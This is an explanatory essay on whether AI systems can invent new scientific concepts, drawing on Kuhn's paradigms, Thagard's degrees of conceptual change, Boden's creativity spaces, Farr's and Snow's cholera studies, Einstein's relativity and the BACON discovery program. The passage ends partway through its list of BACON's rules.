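# Inventing new concepts as the claimed difference between scientific discovery and chess, translation or image recognition

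## The claim and the ideas behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs can beat the best human chess players, translate between languages and name the objects in photographs, all tasks that people once thought would require broad understanding. Many of these programs are narrow systems, built or trained for one kind of task or one field. General systems work across many fields. The main examples today are large language models, which learn from enormous quantities of text and can write about almost any subject.

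Science looks like a natural next step for AI after chess, translation and image recognition, and narrow systems already do some of it. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins. But some people argue that success in those earlier fields won't fully carry over to science, because the greatest scientific advances changed the concepts in which scientists stated their problems. Physicists in 1890 had no concept of a quantum, and geologists in 1950 had no concept of a tectonic plate. On this view, however well a program used the concepts of 1890, it would not have invented new ones.

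### The argument in steps

1. Chess, translation and image recognition each have an output space (the set of answers a system is able to give) that someone fixes in advance: the legal moves, the sentences of the target language, a list of labels.
2. The greatest scientific discoveries bring in concepts that the earlier science lacked, and so change the set of possible answers.
3. A narrow system can only pick from the set it started with.
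4. Success at chess, translation and image recognition therefore says little about whether narrow systems could make the greatest discoveries.
5. Narrow systems therefore cannot replace general ones in science.

The last line follows from the other four only if we also assume that general systems can do what the narrow ones cannot, and that science would be badly off without new concepts. The earlier lines are also open to doubt, because a new concept may be only a new arrangement of old ones. If so, the great discoveries were already in the set of possible arrangements, and a program that searches the set could reach them.

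This argument matters to the choice of which AI to build. General systems carry dangers that a protein-folding program does not, so some people suggest building only specialised tools and using them to find new medicines and materials. That plan would give up the most valuable part of what advanced AI could do for science if the argument holds, but might lose little if it fails.

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a blunt version of the claim in *The Einstein AI model* (2025). He was answering an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that AI would compress a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf replied that language models resemble straight-A students, who do well on exams whose answers the examiner already knows. Copernicus, by contrast, proposed that the Earth orbits the Sun even though everything in his "training dataset"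 would have contradicted it. Wolf applied the same standard to AlphaGo, the Go program whose 37th move in a 2016 game against the champion Lee Sedol astonished experts. He considered the move an excellent answer to a question already set by the rules of Go, and thought the equivalent of Einstein's work would have been inventing Go. He also expected AI to find at least one proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, but said he would not count it as a paradigm shift.

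Wolf criticizes language models, which are general systems. His reasoning supports the view that success on closed questions proves little, but it weakens the idea that general systems will supply what narrow ones lack. His examples also differ in how much they changed existing concepts. Relativity changed what physicists meant by space and time, while CRISPR gene editing, which he lists beside it, put a known bacterial mechanism to a new use and left most of biology's categories unchanged.

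Wolf thinks that the rare great steps come once or twice a year and account for the "lion's share" of a century's progress, with the rest "mostly noise", but he offers no measurement. A reply from the technology publisher O'Reilly accepts that new paradigms need a different kind of AI but objects to dismissing the rest. After the dozen or so famous physicists, it took thousands more to work out and check quantum mechanics, and relativity might have fallen into obscurity without Arthur Eddington's measurements at the solar eclipse of 1919.

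An academic version of the claim appeared a few years earlier in Lauman-Lairson's master's thesis in philosophy, *Can Artificial Intelligence Make Scientific Discoveries?* (2019). Lauman-Lairson accepted that AI could make "puzzle-solving" discoveries. One example was a program called KnIT, which analysed 100,000 papers and picked out nine enzymes of a type that acts on the cancer-preventing protein p53. Biologists had found seven of them in the decade after the papers appeared, and nobody had identified the other two. But Lauman-Lairson argued that AI could not make "conceptual" discoveries, mainly because nobody had managed to formalise analogy or abduction (inferring a hypothesis because it would explain a surprising fact). Every AI program at the time counted as narrow, so the thesis had no general systems to compare them with.

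### Two predictions about chess and translation

Claims like this have a poor record. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program that could beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might decline a game because it would rather talk about poetry. That guess proved wrong in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. In 1960 the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. To translate "the box was in the pen", a translator has to know that toy boxes fit inside playpens but not inside writing pens, and Bar-Hillel thought the idea of giving a machine an encyclopedia of such facts was absurd. By 2016 Google was translating with neural networks that had learned from pairs of sentences, without being given an encyclopedia.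 Bar-Hillel's argument holds up a little better than Hofstadter's, since many of the best machine translations now come from large language models, which have in effect been trained on the encyclopedia. Anyone who says that science is different therefore needs a reason that would not have applied equally well to chess, and the fixed set of answers is meant to be that reason.

### Kuhn's account of how sciences change

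The argument's view of science comes largely from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist who turned to the history and philosophy of science. His book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) describes the development of a science as a cycle. A field matures when its researchers settle on a few solved problems as models of good work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thomas Kuhn* gives Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions and Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry as examples. A paradigm grows around these models, made up of the examples, concepts and standards that researchers in the field share and work within.

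Normal science is Kuhn's name for solving problems inside an accepted paradigm, and it is the usual condition of a mature field. Its problems resemble puzzles, in that the researcher expects a solution to exist and expects familiar methods to find it. Kuhn compared the normal scientist to a chess player who tries one move after another in a given position, and whose attempts are "trials only of themselves, not of the rules of the game." So the contrast between chess and discovery already existed in 1962, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to keep narrow systems out of science, because if normal science resembles chess, so does most of science.

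Normal research is so detailed that it keeps turning up anomalies, which are results that the paradigm didn't predict and can't easily explain. Every paradigm has some, and researchers mostly set them aside. When serious anomalies accumulate, or when one casts doubt on an instrument that much of the field relies on, researchers lose confidence in the paradigm and a crisis begins. They then start to consider rival ideas. If enough leading researchers adopt one of these, the field has gone through a revolution, and normal science resumes under the new paradigm. The new paradigm usually fails to explain something that the old one did. For example, chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance that burning was supposed to release, could explain why metals are so alike, but that explanation was lost with Lavoisier's chemistry. Chemists then stopped asking the question for a long time.

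According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions* (2009), Kuhn thought that a typical revolution brings in little new data and mainly reorganises familiar material, as relativity did. That fits the argument about machines, because it suggests that giving a program more observations of the old sort may not be enough. But Kuhn admitted that he did not know how scientists in a crisis come up with their new ideas, so his theory cannot show that machines lack whatever produces new concepts in people. The encyclopedia adds that virtually no specialist accepts Kuhn's model as correct in detail. Historians who look closely at the supposed revolutionaries find that they relied heavily on older work.

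But Kuhn also held that patient normal science is the surest source of anomalies, and so of revolutions. If so, narrow tools that speed up normal science would bring revolutions closer, even if people still had to carry them through.

### Planets before and after Copernicus

Kuhn called successive paradigms incommensurable. The word comes from geometry, where no unit, however small, measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly. In 1962 he used it for several things, including changes in standards, in what scientists see and in what their words mean. By *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990), he had narrowed it to a difference in how two vocabularies sort things into kinds.

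On this later account, terms for kinds obey a "no-overlap principle". Two kinds may share members only if one lies wholly inside the other, as dogs lie inside mammals. Nothing is both a dog and a cat. If such a creature turned up, people would have to redesign part of the classification rather than just add a word for it.

The word "planet", from the Greek for "wanderer", is an example from astronomy. For Ptolemy, the planets were the bodies that wander against the fixed stars as they circle the Earth: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. For Copernicus, they were the bodies that circle the Sun: Mercury, Venus, the Earth, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. The two groups overlap, but neither contains the other, because only Ptolemy's includes the Sun and the Moon and only Copernicus's includes the Earth. In Ptolemy's vocabulary, "planets travel around the Sun" would imply that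 the Sun travels around itself. The Copernican statement is therefore more than a new claim about the old planets, since it can't be stated properly until the word "planet" refers to a different set of bodies.

New terms often come in groups, together with the laws that use them. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, Kuhn described how students of Newton's mechanics learn "force" and "mass" from examples and from the laws themselves, rather than from definitions in words they already know. The law that force equals mass times acceleration teaches them at once both what mass is and how bodies behave. If Kuhn is right, a program that built its theories only by defining new terms from its old ones might fail to find Newton's.

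An obvious objection is that astronomers could keep two words, "Ptolemy-planet" and "Copernicus-planet". Kuhn allowed this, provided that the borrowed words stay separate from the rest of the vocabulary. He also insisted that a speaker of one language can, with enough effort, come to understand anything said in another, but he denied that the speaker can always translate it. Other philosophers doubt even this limit on translation, since a kind term can change what it refers to without making the two theories untranslatable. On either view, the difficulty is for a system that must keep its existing vocabulary, since one that can learn a new vocabulary faces no barrier in principle.

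In his later account, Kuhn also redefined a revolution as a development that requires a local change in classification. Revolutions in this sense are smaller and much more common, and they usually leave science with more specialties than before. Some specialties split off from a parent field, and others, such as molecular biology, arise where two existing fields seem to overlap. Under this definition, one can also ask how large a given change is.

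### Degrees of conceptual change

Conceptual change can mean anything from one added term to a new way of classifying everything. The philosopher Paul Thagard tried to put the possibilities in order. Thagard (1990) argued that changing one's concepts involves more than changing one's beliefs, and that it comes in degrees. His book *Conceptual Revolutions* (1992) treats a science's concepts as a network. Some links say that one thing is a kind of another, some that it is a part of another, and others record rules and instances. The more of this structure a change disturbs, the more radical it is. Bozdag and De Benedetto (2022), in *Taking Up Thagard's Challenge*, list the degrees with examples, which fall into four groups:

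| What changes | Thagard's degrees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only, in the old concepts | New instance, new rule | Whales eat sardines |
| A new term or link | New part, new kind-relation, new concept | "Sound wave" |
| The grouping of kinds | Merging two kinds, moving a kind to another branch | Darwin places humans among the animals |
| The principle of grouping | "Tree switching" | Darwin groups living things by descent instead of by form |

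By this measure, Copernicus moved the Earth to another branch by classifying it as a planet. The CRISPR discovery is near the top of the table, among the mild changes.

Thagard thought that belief revision, a branch of logic that studies how to change a set of beliefs when new information conflicts with it, could handle only the mildest conceptual changes. Bozdag and De Benedetto responded by revising the network of concepts directly. Their procedure adds the new piece, fills in the links it implies, and keeps only the parts that still form a consistent tree. It reproduces eight of Thagard's nine degrees of conceptual change (he counts weak and strong rules separately). The exception is tree switching, which changes how someone interprets the whole network from outside. So a mechanical procedure can carry out even quite drastic regrouping, but it can't propose a new piece such as "humans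 are a kind of mammal". It can only work out what follows once someone supplies that piece.

### Exploring a space and transforming it

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden (2009) draws a related distinction between exploring a conceptual space and transforming it. A conceptual space is the set of ideas allowed by the rules of a style of thinking, such as a theory of molecules or a school of painting. Exploring it means finding ideas that the rules already permit, while transforming it means changing or dropping a rule so that people can have ideas that were previously impossible. Chemists who took organic molecules to be strings of carbon atoms could not have proposed a ring for benzene. Friedrich von Kekulé proposed one by letting the string close on itself, and generations of chemists then explored the compounds that this allowed.

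In her essay for the National Humanities Center, *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), Boden uses chess as an example of a space that is finite but far too large to exhaust. Exploring such a space can be hard and original work. Boden wrote in 2009 that exploration makes up the vast majority of the work of scientists who have historically new ideas, and even Watson and Crick spent most of their time on it.

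Boden concedes that her distinction between exploration and transformation is not sharp, which makes it less useful to the argument about narrow systems. Any change to a rule, however trivial, makes something new possible, so someone has to judge which changes are deep. Alan Bundy, an AI researcher, raised a second difficulty in a comment on the 2010 essay. He argued that transforming one space is also exploring a larger one. In rugby, a team that finds a new tactic explores the game. A board that rewrites the rules of the scrum transforms the game, but it also explores the space of possible rules. Boden's answer to this line of thought is that exploring leaves the starting rules alone and transforming alters some of them. That is true, but it does not settle whether a machine can alter them. Bundy's worry about machines was that a human programmer has usually done the hard part already by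 building the larger space.

Boden thought the hardest kind of creativity for a machine was combining familiar ideas, not transformation. Evolutionary programs, which make random changes to their own rules and keep the best results, already transformed their spaces. The difficulty was judging the results, which she thought was easier in science than in art because scientists can often state what they are looking for. Combining ideas was harder because no program in 2009 had anything like an adult's stock of knowledge to draw on. Large language models have changed that, which is a reason to expect more from general systems than Wolf does.

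### What "fixed" can refer to

When someone says that a system works within a fixed set, they could mean any of three things. The output space is the set of answers the system can give. The hypothesis space is the set of rules or theories a learner can represent. This comes closest to what Kuhn had in mind when he wrote that a conceptual scheme "supplies and bounds the set of beliefs it is possible to conceive". The internal representation is the set of features the system computes between input and output, which its designers need not have named.

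The step-by-step argument is only about the output space, which may not be enough. Suppose a program's only task is to predict where Mars will appear in the sky on a given night. The set of possible answers is every position in the sky, whether the program uses Ptolemy's model or Copernicus's.

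## The case that inventing concepts is a real barrier

A fixed output space may not by itself prevent a learner from inventing new concepts, so people who believe in a real barrier have looked for it in the data a learner receives, the errors it learns from, and the standards used to judge which ideas are worth keeping.

### Cholera and the missing variable

Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing their prediction errors on data, and someone has decided beforehand what those data record. *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (Djajadikerta, 2026) argues that this limits a system to the concepts already in its data. After the cholera epidemic of 1849, William Farr, the statistician at the General Register Office in London, found that death rates were lower in districts higher above the Thames. Like many doctors of the time, he blamed foul air, which he thought collected on low ground.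 A program trained on his records might have found subtler patterns and predicted which neighbourhoods would suffer most in the next epidemic. But according to Djajadikerta, it could not have arrived at the idea of a microbe living in water, because nobody had recorded such a thing. Developing that idea took researchers like Louis Pasteur and Robert Koch, who worked with microscopes and culture dishes.

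Farr's result was the kind that a learning program finds easily. Eyler (2001), in *The changing assessments of John Snow's and William Farr's cholera studies*, reports Farr's formula, in which the death rate in a district *e* feet above the river's high-water mark was proportional to 1/(*e* + 12.8). The formula gave 99 deaths per 10,000 people at 10 feet, 34 at 50 feet and 6 at 350 feet. The recorded rates were 102, 34 and 7. Other doctors admired the law, and the medical officer for Liverpool reported that it also held in his city.

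But extracts from Farr's 1852 report, in the General Register Office's *Atmosphere, Thames water, and elevation*, show that he also grouped London's districts by the source of their water. Cholera killed 15 people in 10,000 where the water came from the Thames well upstream, at Kew and Hammersmith. It killed 48 where the water came from smaller rivers, and 123 where it came from the Thames between Battersea and Waterloo Bridge, among the sewers. The effects of water and height were hard to separate, because low districts also tended to have the worst water. Modern statistical methods, applied to the same 38 districts, find separate effects of water supply, height and poverty. A program given all of Farr's tables could therefore have identified water as a possible cause.

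It would still have lacked the microbe, but so did everyone else in 1849, and they proposed unseen causes anyway. Farr believed in "cholerine", an organic substance known only by its effects, which could multiply in air, water or food. The London doctor John Snow came closer. He later summarised his reasoning in *Cholera and the Water Supply in the South Districts of London*. Cholera passes from person to person and begins in the gut instead of with general illness, so he concluded that the harmful matter must enter by the mouth, multiply in the gut and pass out to infect others. He also compared cholera to smallpox and syphilis, which people already knew to be contagious. Farr quoted Snow's theory at length in his report and called it in many respects the most important one yet.

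So Snow reached the essential idea without a microscope, but he couldn't have got it from a table of deaths by district. He needed to know how the disease progressed in a patient and how other diseases spread. This suggests that Djajadikerta's argument is stronger when limited to narrow systems. A program given only death registers may be able to introduce an unseen cause, but it lacks the knowledge of other subjects it would need to choose the right one.

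The figures on water did not change Farr's mind at first, because he could explain them with his theory. He treated dirty water as one more source of bad air, and used an estimate that about four million gallons a day evaporated from the Thames in London. When cholera returned in 1853, he asked the water companies where they drew their supplies. The Lambeth Company had moved its intake upstream, out of reach of London's sewage, but its competitor, the Southwark and Vauxhall Company, had not. According to *Historiographical Unpacking*, an account of how Snow's research developed, Farr thought a decisive test would need two groups of people alike in everything except their water, and he doubted that London could provide them. But Snow saw, partly from one of Farr's own tables, that both companies had laid pipes along the same streets in parts of south London.

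In 1854 Snow went from house to house to find out which company had supplied water to the people who died, and Farr told his registrars to record the same thing for later deaths. In the first seven weeks Snow traced 509 deaths to houses with the dirtier water and 93 to houses with the cleaner water. He did not yet know how many houses each company served, so his critics had reason to hesitate. Farr now accepted that water carried cholera, but only as one route among several. He came to see it as the main route after the epidemic of 1866, when deaths were concentrated among people who drank from a single contaminated reservoir in east London. He had once relied on chemistry, but by then he had also begun to draw on Pasteur's biology. Even so, he kept a version of the elevation law in both of his later cholera reports.

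The lack of the right data therefore held back Farr, the best medical statistician in England, as much as it would have held back a machine. New data changed his mind, including some he had asked for himself. Djajadikerta's argument is strong against a program that must work from a fixed table of data, but much weaker against one, narrow or general, that can request measurements or run experiments.

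### General relativity without an error to correct

Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, asks in *LLMs can't jump* whether an AI with the knowledge available to Albert Einstein could have invented general relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. This is a harder case than Farr's, because Farr had an epidemic to explain, while the accepted theory of gravity had almost nothing wrong with it. Zahavy thinks current language models could not have done it.

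A neural network learns from a measure of its own error, adjusting itself in whichever direction makes the error smaller. Newton's theory of gravity left very little error to reduce. The theory involves two kinds of mass: inertial mass, which is how hard a body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass, which is how strongly gravity pulls on it. If *g* is the strength of gravity, the acceleration *a* of a falling body follows from

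inertial mass × *a* = gravitational mass × *g*

If the two masses are equal, they cancel out and everything falls at the same rate. Newton confirmed that they are equal to about one part in a thousand, and Loránd Eötvös's later experiments confirmed it to one part in a billion. The only known anomaly was in the orbit of Mercury, whose closest point to the Sun shifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers attributed the extra shift to the pull of an undiscovered planet, which they called Vulcan, rather than to a flaw in the theory.

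In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, his 1905 theory of space and time. The theory covered only observers moving at constant velocity, and he wanted to extend it to acceleration. He realized that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. The elevator thought experiment shows the reverse. A physicist stands in a closed box that is accelerating steadily through empty space. When the physicist lets go of some objects, the floor accelerates toward them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate whatever they are made of, as they would on Earth. Einstein concluded that, within a small region, gravity and acceleration are the same thing. This equivalence principle explained why inertial and gravitational mass are equal, which Newton's physics had left unexplained. By 1912 Einstein had worked out that gravity should bend light and slow clocks.

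He still needed the mathematics, and turned to his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician. They settled on the geometry of curved spaces and wrote down an expression very close to the final one. But a new theory also had to reproduce Newton's law wherever gravity is weak and constant in time, and they wrongly concluded that theirs did not, because of a mistaken assumption about such fields. They abandoned it and in 1913 published ten complicated equations with no clear geometrical meaning. By the summer of 1915 Einstein knew that these equations gave the wrong orbit for Mercury and could not account for rotation. That November he went back to his earlier approach and presented a paper every week for four weeks. The third paper got Mercury's orbit right, and the fourth gave the finished equations:

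Rᵢₖ − ½gᵢₖR = −κTᵢₖ

The left side describes how spacetime curves. The right side describes the matter and energy in it, multiplied by a constant.

Zahavy classifies the reasoning in this story with a scheme from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Deduction applies a rule to a case to get a result, as when an astronomer uses Newton's laws to calculate an orbit. Induction works out the rule from many cases and their results. Abduction starts from a surprising result and infers a case or a new rule that would explain it. Zahavy believes that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the abductive jump to new axioms. He argues that induction could not have produced the equivalence principle, because the data contained no significant error to learn from, and that deduction could not have produced it either, because deduction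 has to be given its axioms.

Zahavy accepts that models could do much of Einstein's work. A model could search the literature and notice that a constant speed of light conflicts with Newton's absolute time. Zahavy also counts modelling a theory of gravity on James Clerk Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism as deduction, although he expects models to struggle to find that idea because nothing in the data called for replacing Newton's theory. Given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915, a model could plausibly derive the final equations. It could even find the mistake that delayed Einstein and Grossmann by two years, by checking which of their assumptions to drop. That covers most of the work after 1912 and leaves the equivalence principle as the main step that models couldn't reach.

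Zahavy excludes it on the grounds that Einstein got there by imagining physical sensations, and a language model has only words. He therefore wants AI systems to have simulated worlds they can act in. A video generator, he says, shows an apple falling only because unsupported objects usually fall in its training videos. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, a system would need to be able to cut the elevator's cable and see what happens. Zahavy sees a beginning in Genie, a Google DeepMind system that generates worlds a user can act in.

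Errors of prediction did not prompt Einstein's work, but he had another kind of error to work with, a conflict between two theories. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance. In special relativity, no influence travels faster than light, and observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same instant. The two theories could not both be right. Zahavy partly concedes this when he says that a model could flag such a conflict, but he adds that finding an error is different from fixing it. That is also true of errors of prediction. Astronomers could not tell from the anomaly in Mercury's orbit how to repair Newton's theory, and they searched for a planet that did not exist.

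A program could learn from contradictions as well as from failed predictions. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "reverse" version of proof checkers such as Lean, which test whether a conclusion follows from fixed axioms. The reverse version would start with temporary axioms, derive their consequences, and revise the axioms whenever the consequences contradicted one another or the data. The system is only a proposal, but nothing in Zahavy's argument rules it out.

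Zahavy's own historical account also includes ordinary prediction errors. The 1913 equations gave the wrong orbit for Mercury, which counted against them, and the later equations gave the right one, which supported them. These results helped Einstein see when he had gone wrong and when he was nearly finished, although Mercury's orbit did not start his search.

The word "structurally" implies that no amount of further training would help, and Einstein's case can't show that. Abduction as Peirce defined it includes much smaller steps than relativity. The astronomers who inferred Vulcan used abduction when they kept Newton's laws and guessed at a hidden cause. Zahavy also counts the ARC puzzles as a test of abduction. In these puzzles, the solver works out a hidden rule from two to five pairs of grids. If a language model can solve them, it has some capacity for abduction, and the open question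 is how far that capacity extends.

The elevator is also a doubtful example of something that only the senses can supply. Newton's mechanics already implies that loose objects in an accelerating box will seem to fall together, so a program could have deduced what the physicist would see. Einstein's new step was to treat the box and the gravitational field as the same situation, where others would have seen two situations that happen to look alike. A simulation built on Newton's laws would show the same scene but would not supply that step. Zahavy allows that in mathematics the jump may rest on an abstract landscape of formal systems, with no physical world involved.

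The argument still supports a narrower conclusion, that almost nothing would have led a program built only to reduce prediction errors to look for general relativity. This applies to many narrow systems, including those that forecast the weather or predict protein shapes, but not to a system that also compares theories with each other, and a general system has more theories to compare.

### Lorentz, Einstein and the choice between equals

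Even if a program invents a new set of concepts, a person or procedure still has to recognise them as an improvement. This can be harder in science than in chess, where the rules determine who has won, because two scientific theories can disagree about what exists and still predict the same measurements.

Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light waves travelled through an invisible substance called the ether. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths, expecting the Earth's motion through the ether to delay one beam more than the other. They detected no difference. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether in his theory by proposing that objects moving through it shrink in the direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Einstein instead started from the principles that the laws of physics and the speed of light are the same for everyone in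 uniform motion, and his theory didn't need the ether. Djajadikerta points out that both theories at first explained the known data about equally well.

They also shared a formula. To convert a time *t* at position *x* into the time for an observer moving at speed *v*, where *c* is the speed of light, both used

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

Zahavy notes that earlier physicists such as Henri Poincaré had called t′ a "fictitious time", while Einstein treated it simply as time. They disagreed about ontology, the kinds of things that a theory says exist. A program that scored theories only by how well they fitted the data would have given both the same score.

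Djajadikerta expects worse results from "AI scientists", systems that carry out every step of research from reading the literature to writing the paper. These systems have to rank their own ideas, and the easiest way is to check them against accepted science, for instance through simulated peer review. In Einstein's day, such a test might well have favoured Lorentz over Einstein. Lord Kelvin, the leading figure in British physics, had said that the ether was the one thing in physics to be certain of.

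Shalyt and colleagues find a similar pull in how language models learn. A model is trained first to predict the most likely next word and then to give answers that human raters approve of, and both stages push it towards the consensus. The researchers think that new ideas are easy to produce, but that judging which of the strange ones deserve years of work, as Einstein did with relativity, is hard. Physicists rarely write down how they make that judgement, so models have few examples to learn from.

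The tests that developers use may make this worse. Wolf extended his complaint about straight-A students to the hardest AI benchmarks. He suggested measuring instead whether a model can challenge its own training data, build general proposals from tiny hints and ask questions that open up new research. One way would be to test a model on a recent discovery it has not read about, although he admitted this is difficult when models train on nearly everything. He thought current models mostly filled gaps between things people already knew. Nolan (2025) reported in *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’* that in June 2025 Wolf still thought current systems were unlikely to make the discoveries that some leading laboratories hoped for.

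The evidence that automated judges suppress new concepts is thin. Djajadikerta cites a study of 41 million papers, which found that scientists who use AI publish more and are cited more, but that AI-assisted research as a whole covers about five per cent less ground. This narrowing probably occurs because AI works best where data are plentiful. The study measured which topics people chose and did not test how automated reviewers treat unfamiliar ideas. Human reviewers resist such ideas too, as Djajadikerta acknowledges. The real danger may be uniformity, because thousands of copies of one automated reviewer would all make the same mistakes. Human reviewers disagree with one another, and human science has had room for outsiders like Einstein, who was a clerk in the Bern patent office in 1905.

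Fit and agreement are not the only things that a program can score, however. It can also prefer simple theories. One way to do this is the minimum description length principle, which favours the theory with the smallest total of

length of the theory + length of the data once the theory is known

Lorentz's and Einstein's theories fitted the data equally well, so the second part would be about the same for both. The first part would favour Einstein's theory, which needed neither an ether nor a separate assumption about shrinking objects. The score also rewards unification, because one theory that covers two sets of facts is usually shorter than two theories. Maxwell replaced a collection of separate laws about electricity and magnetism with four equations. Those equations implied the existence of waves that nobody had yet detected and that later made radio possible.

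Some programs, such as AI Feynman, already search for the simplest equation that explains a set of data. In a test on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, AI Feynman recovered all of them, while earlier software had found 71. But the data were clean, people had chosen the variables in advance, and physicists already knew the equations.

No program can compute the shortest possible description in every case, so programs have to approximate it. A theory's length also depends on the language it is written in. A new concept takes space to define and saves space only after many uses, so a score based on length tends to favour the old vocabulary at first. Zahavy applies this point to relativity, arguing that a program searching for short descriptions might have added the planet Vulcan rather than a new geometry.

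Simple theories can also be wrong. J. J. Thomson's model of the atom, with electrons scattered through a ball of positive charge, was simple and matched what physicists knew. Farr's elevation law was a short formula that fitted the death rates closely, and it would have scored very highly on simplicity and fit. Shalyt and colleagues add that some subjects may have no simple theory to find. Physicists can often study one scale of size or energy at a time, which keeps their laws compact. In much of chemistry and biology the scales cannot be separated, so accurate prediction without explanation may be the best anyone can get.

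A score for simplicity would therefore have helped with the ether and misled people about cholera. New observations settled the cholera question, and relativity won partly because it led to many results that Lorentz's theory had not, including the equivalence of mass and energy. A program could look for such results too, by working out what else each theory implies before choosing between them.

### The empty space in the table

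Shalyt and colleagues also looked at what AI has discovered in physics so far. They sort discoveries, by people and by machines, into three rough categories:

| Category | What is new | Human examples | AI examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A solution or capability | Transistors, antennas | Predicting protein shapes and weather |
| B | An equation or law | Kepler's laws, the Standard Model of particle physics | A formula for the concentration of dark matter |
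| C | A mathematical framework or principle | Calculus, field theory | ? |

The question mark is theirs. They found that, as of July 2026, no AI had successfully used a new principle or invented a new mathematical framework in physics. They did not find the trend encouraging either. Human physics moved from predicting patterns to finding laws, and then to principles that explained the laws. AI for physics began with programs that searched for explicit equations, but its best-known recent successes are neural networks that predict very well without giving a theory. They attributed this to what people have chosen to build, not to any law of nature.

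A predictor of this kind also can't have a crisis in Kuhn's sense. Scientists can ask which of a theory's assumptions led to a bad prediction, but when a neural network makes one, its developers usually retrain it, and the anomaly disappears without anyone having to explain it. The results can be useful while staying close to what people already know. Djajadikerta gives the example of GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, most of them made by swapping elements within known types of structure.

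Shalyt and colleagues think that AI cannot pick the right question or principle, and that this is closer to a problem of judgement than of imagination. They do not think it lacks creativity, and they cite as evidence AlphaGo's move 37, which Wolf had discounted, and two mathematical results from 2026.

The empty space in their table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Category C mostly concerns mathematics. Plate tectonics and the germ theory of disease changed what scientists thought the world contained, but neither depended on a new mathematical framework. The Standard Model, which added new kinds of particles, appears under B. An AI could therefore bring about a large conceptual change without filling the space. The paper also acknowledges that the boundaries between the categories are unclear. The solution of Einstein's equations that revealed black holes technically belongs near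 A. Their example of Category C from pure mathematics is a framework that unifies formulas for constants such as π. It draws on a 2024 paper whose title describes the discovery as "algorithm-assisted".

It is also unclear how soon a program should have made a Category C discovery. The human examples are spread over more than three centuries, and programs have been searching for physical laws for only about fifty years. Shalyt and colleagues raise the possibility that people, too, may have no simple, testable revolutions in physics left to make, since the last few decades have not produced one. To find out where the difficulty lies, they suggest giving an AI an artificial world with hidden laws, or withholding a known theory and asking the AI to rediscover it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test of the second kind, in which a model would be trained on nothing later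 than 1911 to see whether it discovers general relativity. If AI systems passed such tests and still found no new theory of the real world, the state of physics might explain the failure better than a limitation of the machines.

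## The case that it is ordinary problem solving

Researchers were running small versions of the rediscovery test by the late 1970s. At Carnegie Mellon University, Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who had helped found AI, worked with Pat Langley and Gary Bradshaw on a program called BACON. They gave it measurements like those physicists and chemists had used in earlier centuries, but withheld the laws to see whether it would find them. It often did, and in the process it introduced quantities that were not in the data. The group, which the computer scientist Jan Zytkow later joined, argued that even revolutionary science consists of the same mental steps as solving a puzzle or choosing a chess move.

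### Discovery as search

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, asked whether discovery needs a theory of its own. They define a problem as having a starting position, operations that turn one position into another, and a test for success. Solving it means searching the positions that the operations can reach, which are board positions for a chess player and formulas for a physicist. There are usually far too many to try them all, so the solver relies on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for picking promising moves.

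Simon (1987), in *The Scientist as Problem Solver*, extended the list to experiments, instruments, problems and representations (the terms in which scientists describe what they study). On this view, a new set of concepts is one more thing to search for. Simon also thought that "insight" was another name for recognition, the ordinary act of seeing something and knowing what it is. He thought psychologists did not need the word "genius".

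The 1981 paper admits two differences between science and puzzles. Science involves many people over many years, and its goals are often vague. In the puzzle of the missionaries and cannibals, the solver knows what counts as success: everyone crosses the river and nobody gets eaten. Darwin had no such target when he tried to bring order to a mass of facts about species and fossils. But a large, vague problem breaks down into smaller ones, and Simon and his co-authors thought that solving those was ordinary problem solving.

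Simon and colleagues agreed with Kuhn's comparison of normal science to chess. They likened normal science to the work of an expert, who recognises the type of problem and applies a "strong method" made for it. A beginner has to use weak methods, such as trial and error or trying to reduce the difference between the present position and the goal. These methods are slow, but they work in any subject because they need little knowledge of it. They observed that revolutionary science looks like the work of beginners, because nobody is an expert in an unexplored field.

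That comparison helps narrow systems less than it seems to. A program that predicts protein shapes is powerful because it is fitted to one subject. On Simon's account, scientists in a revolution have to work without that kind of power and need methods that apply to any field. Still, a small, narrow system can use a general method. BACON only found equations in tables of measurements, but the tables could come from astronomy, physics or chemistry.

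### Kepler's law in three steps

BACON takes its name from Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century philosopher who wanted scientists to build up their laws from observations. Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, give its three basic rules:

- If two quantities rise together, calculate their ratio.
- If one rises while the other falls, calculate their product.
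- If a quantity stays nearly constant, propose that it always does.

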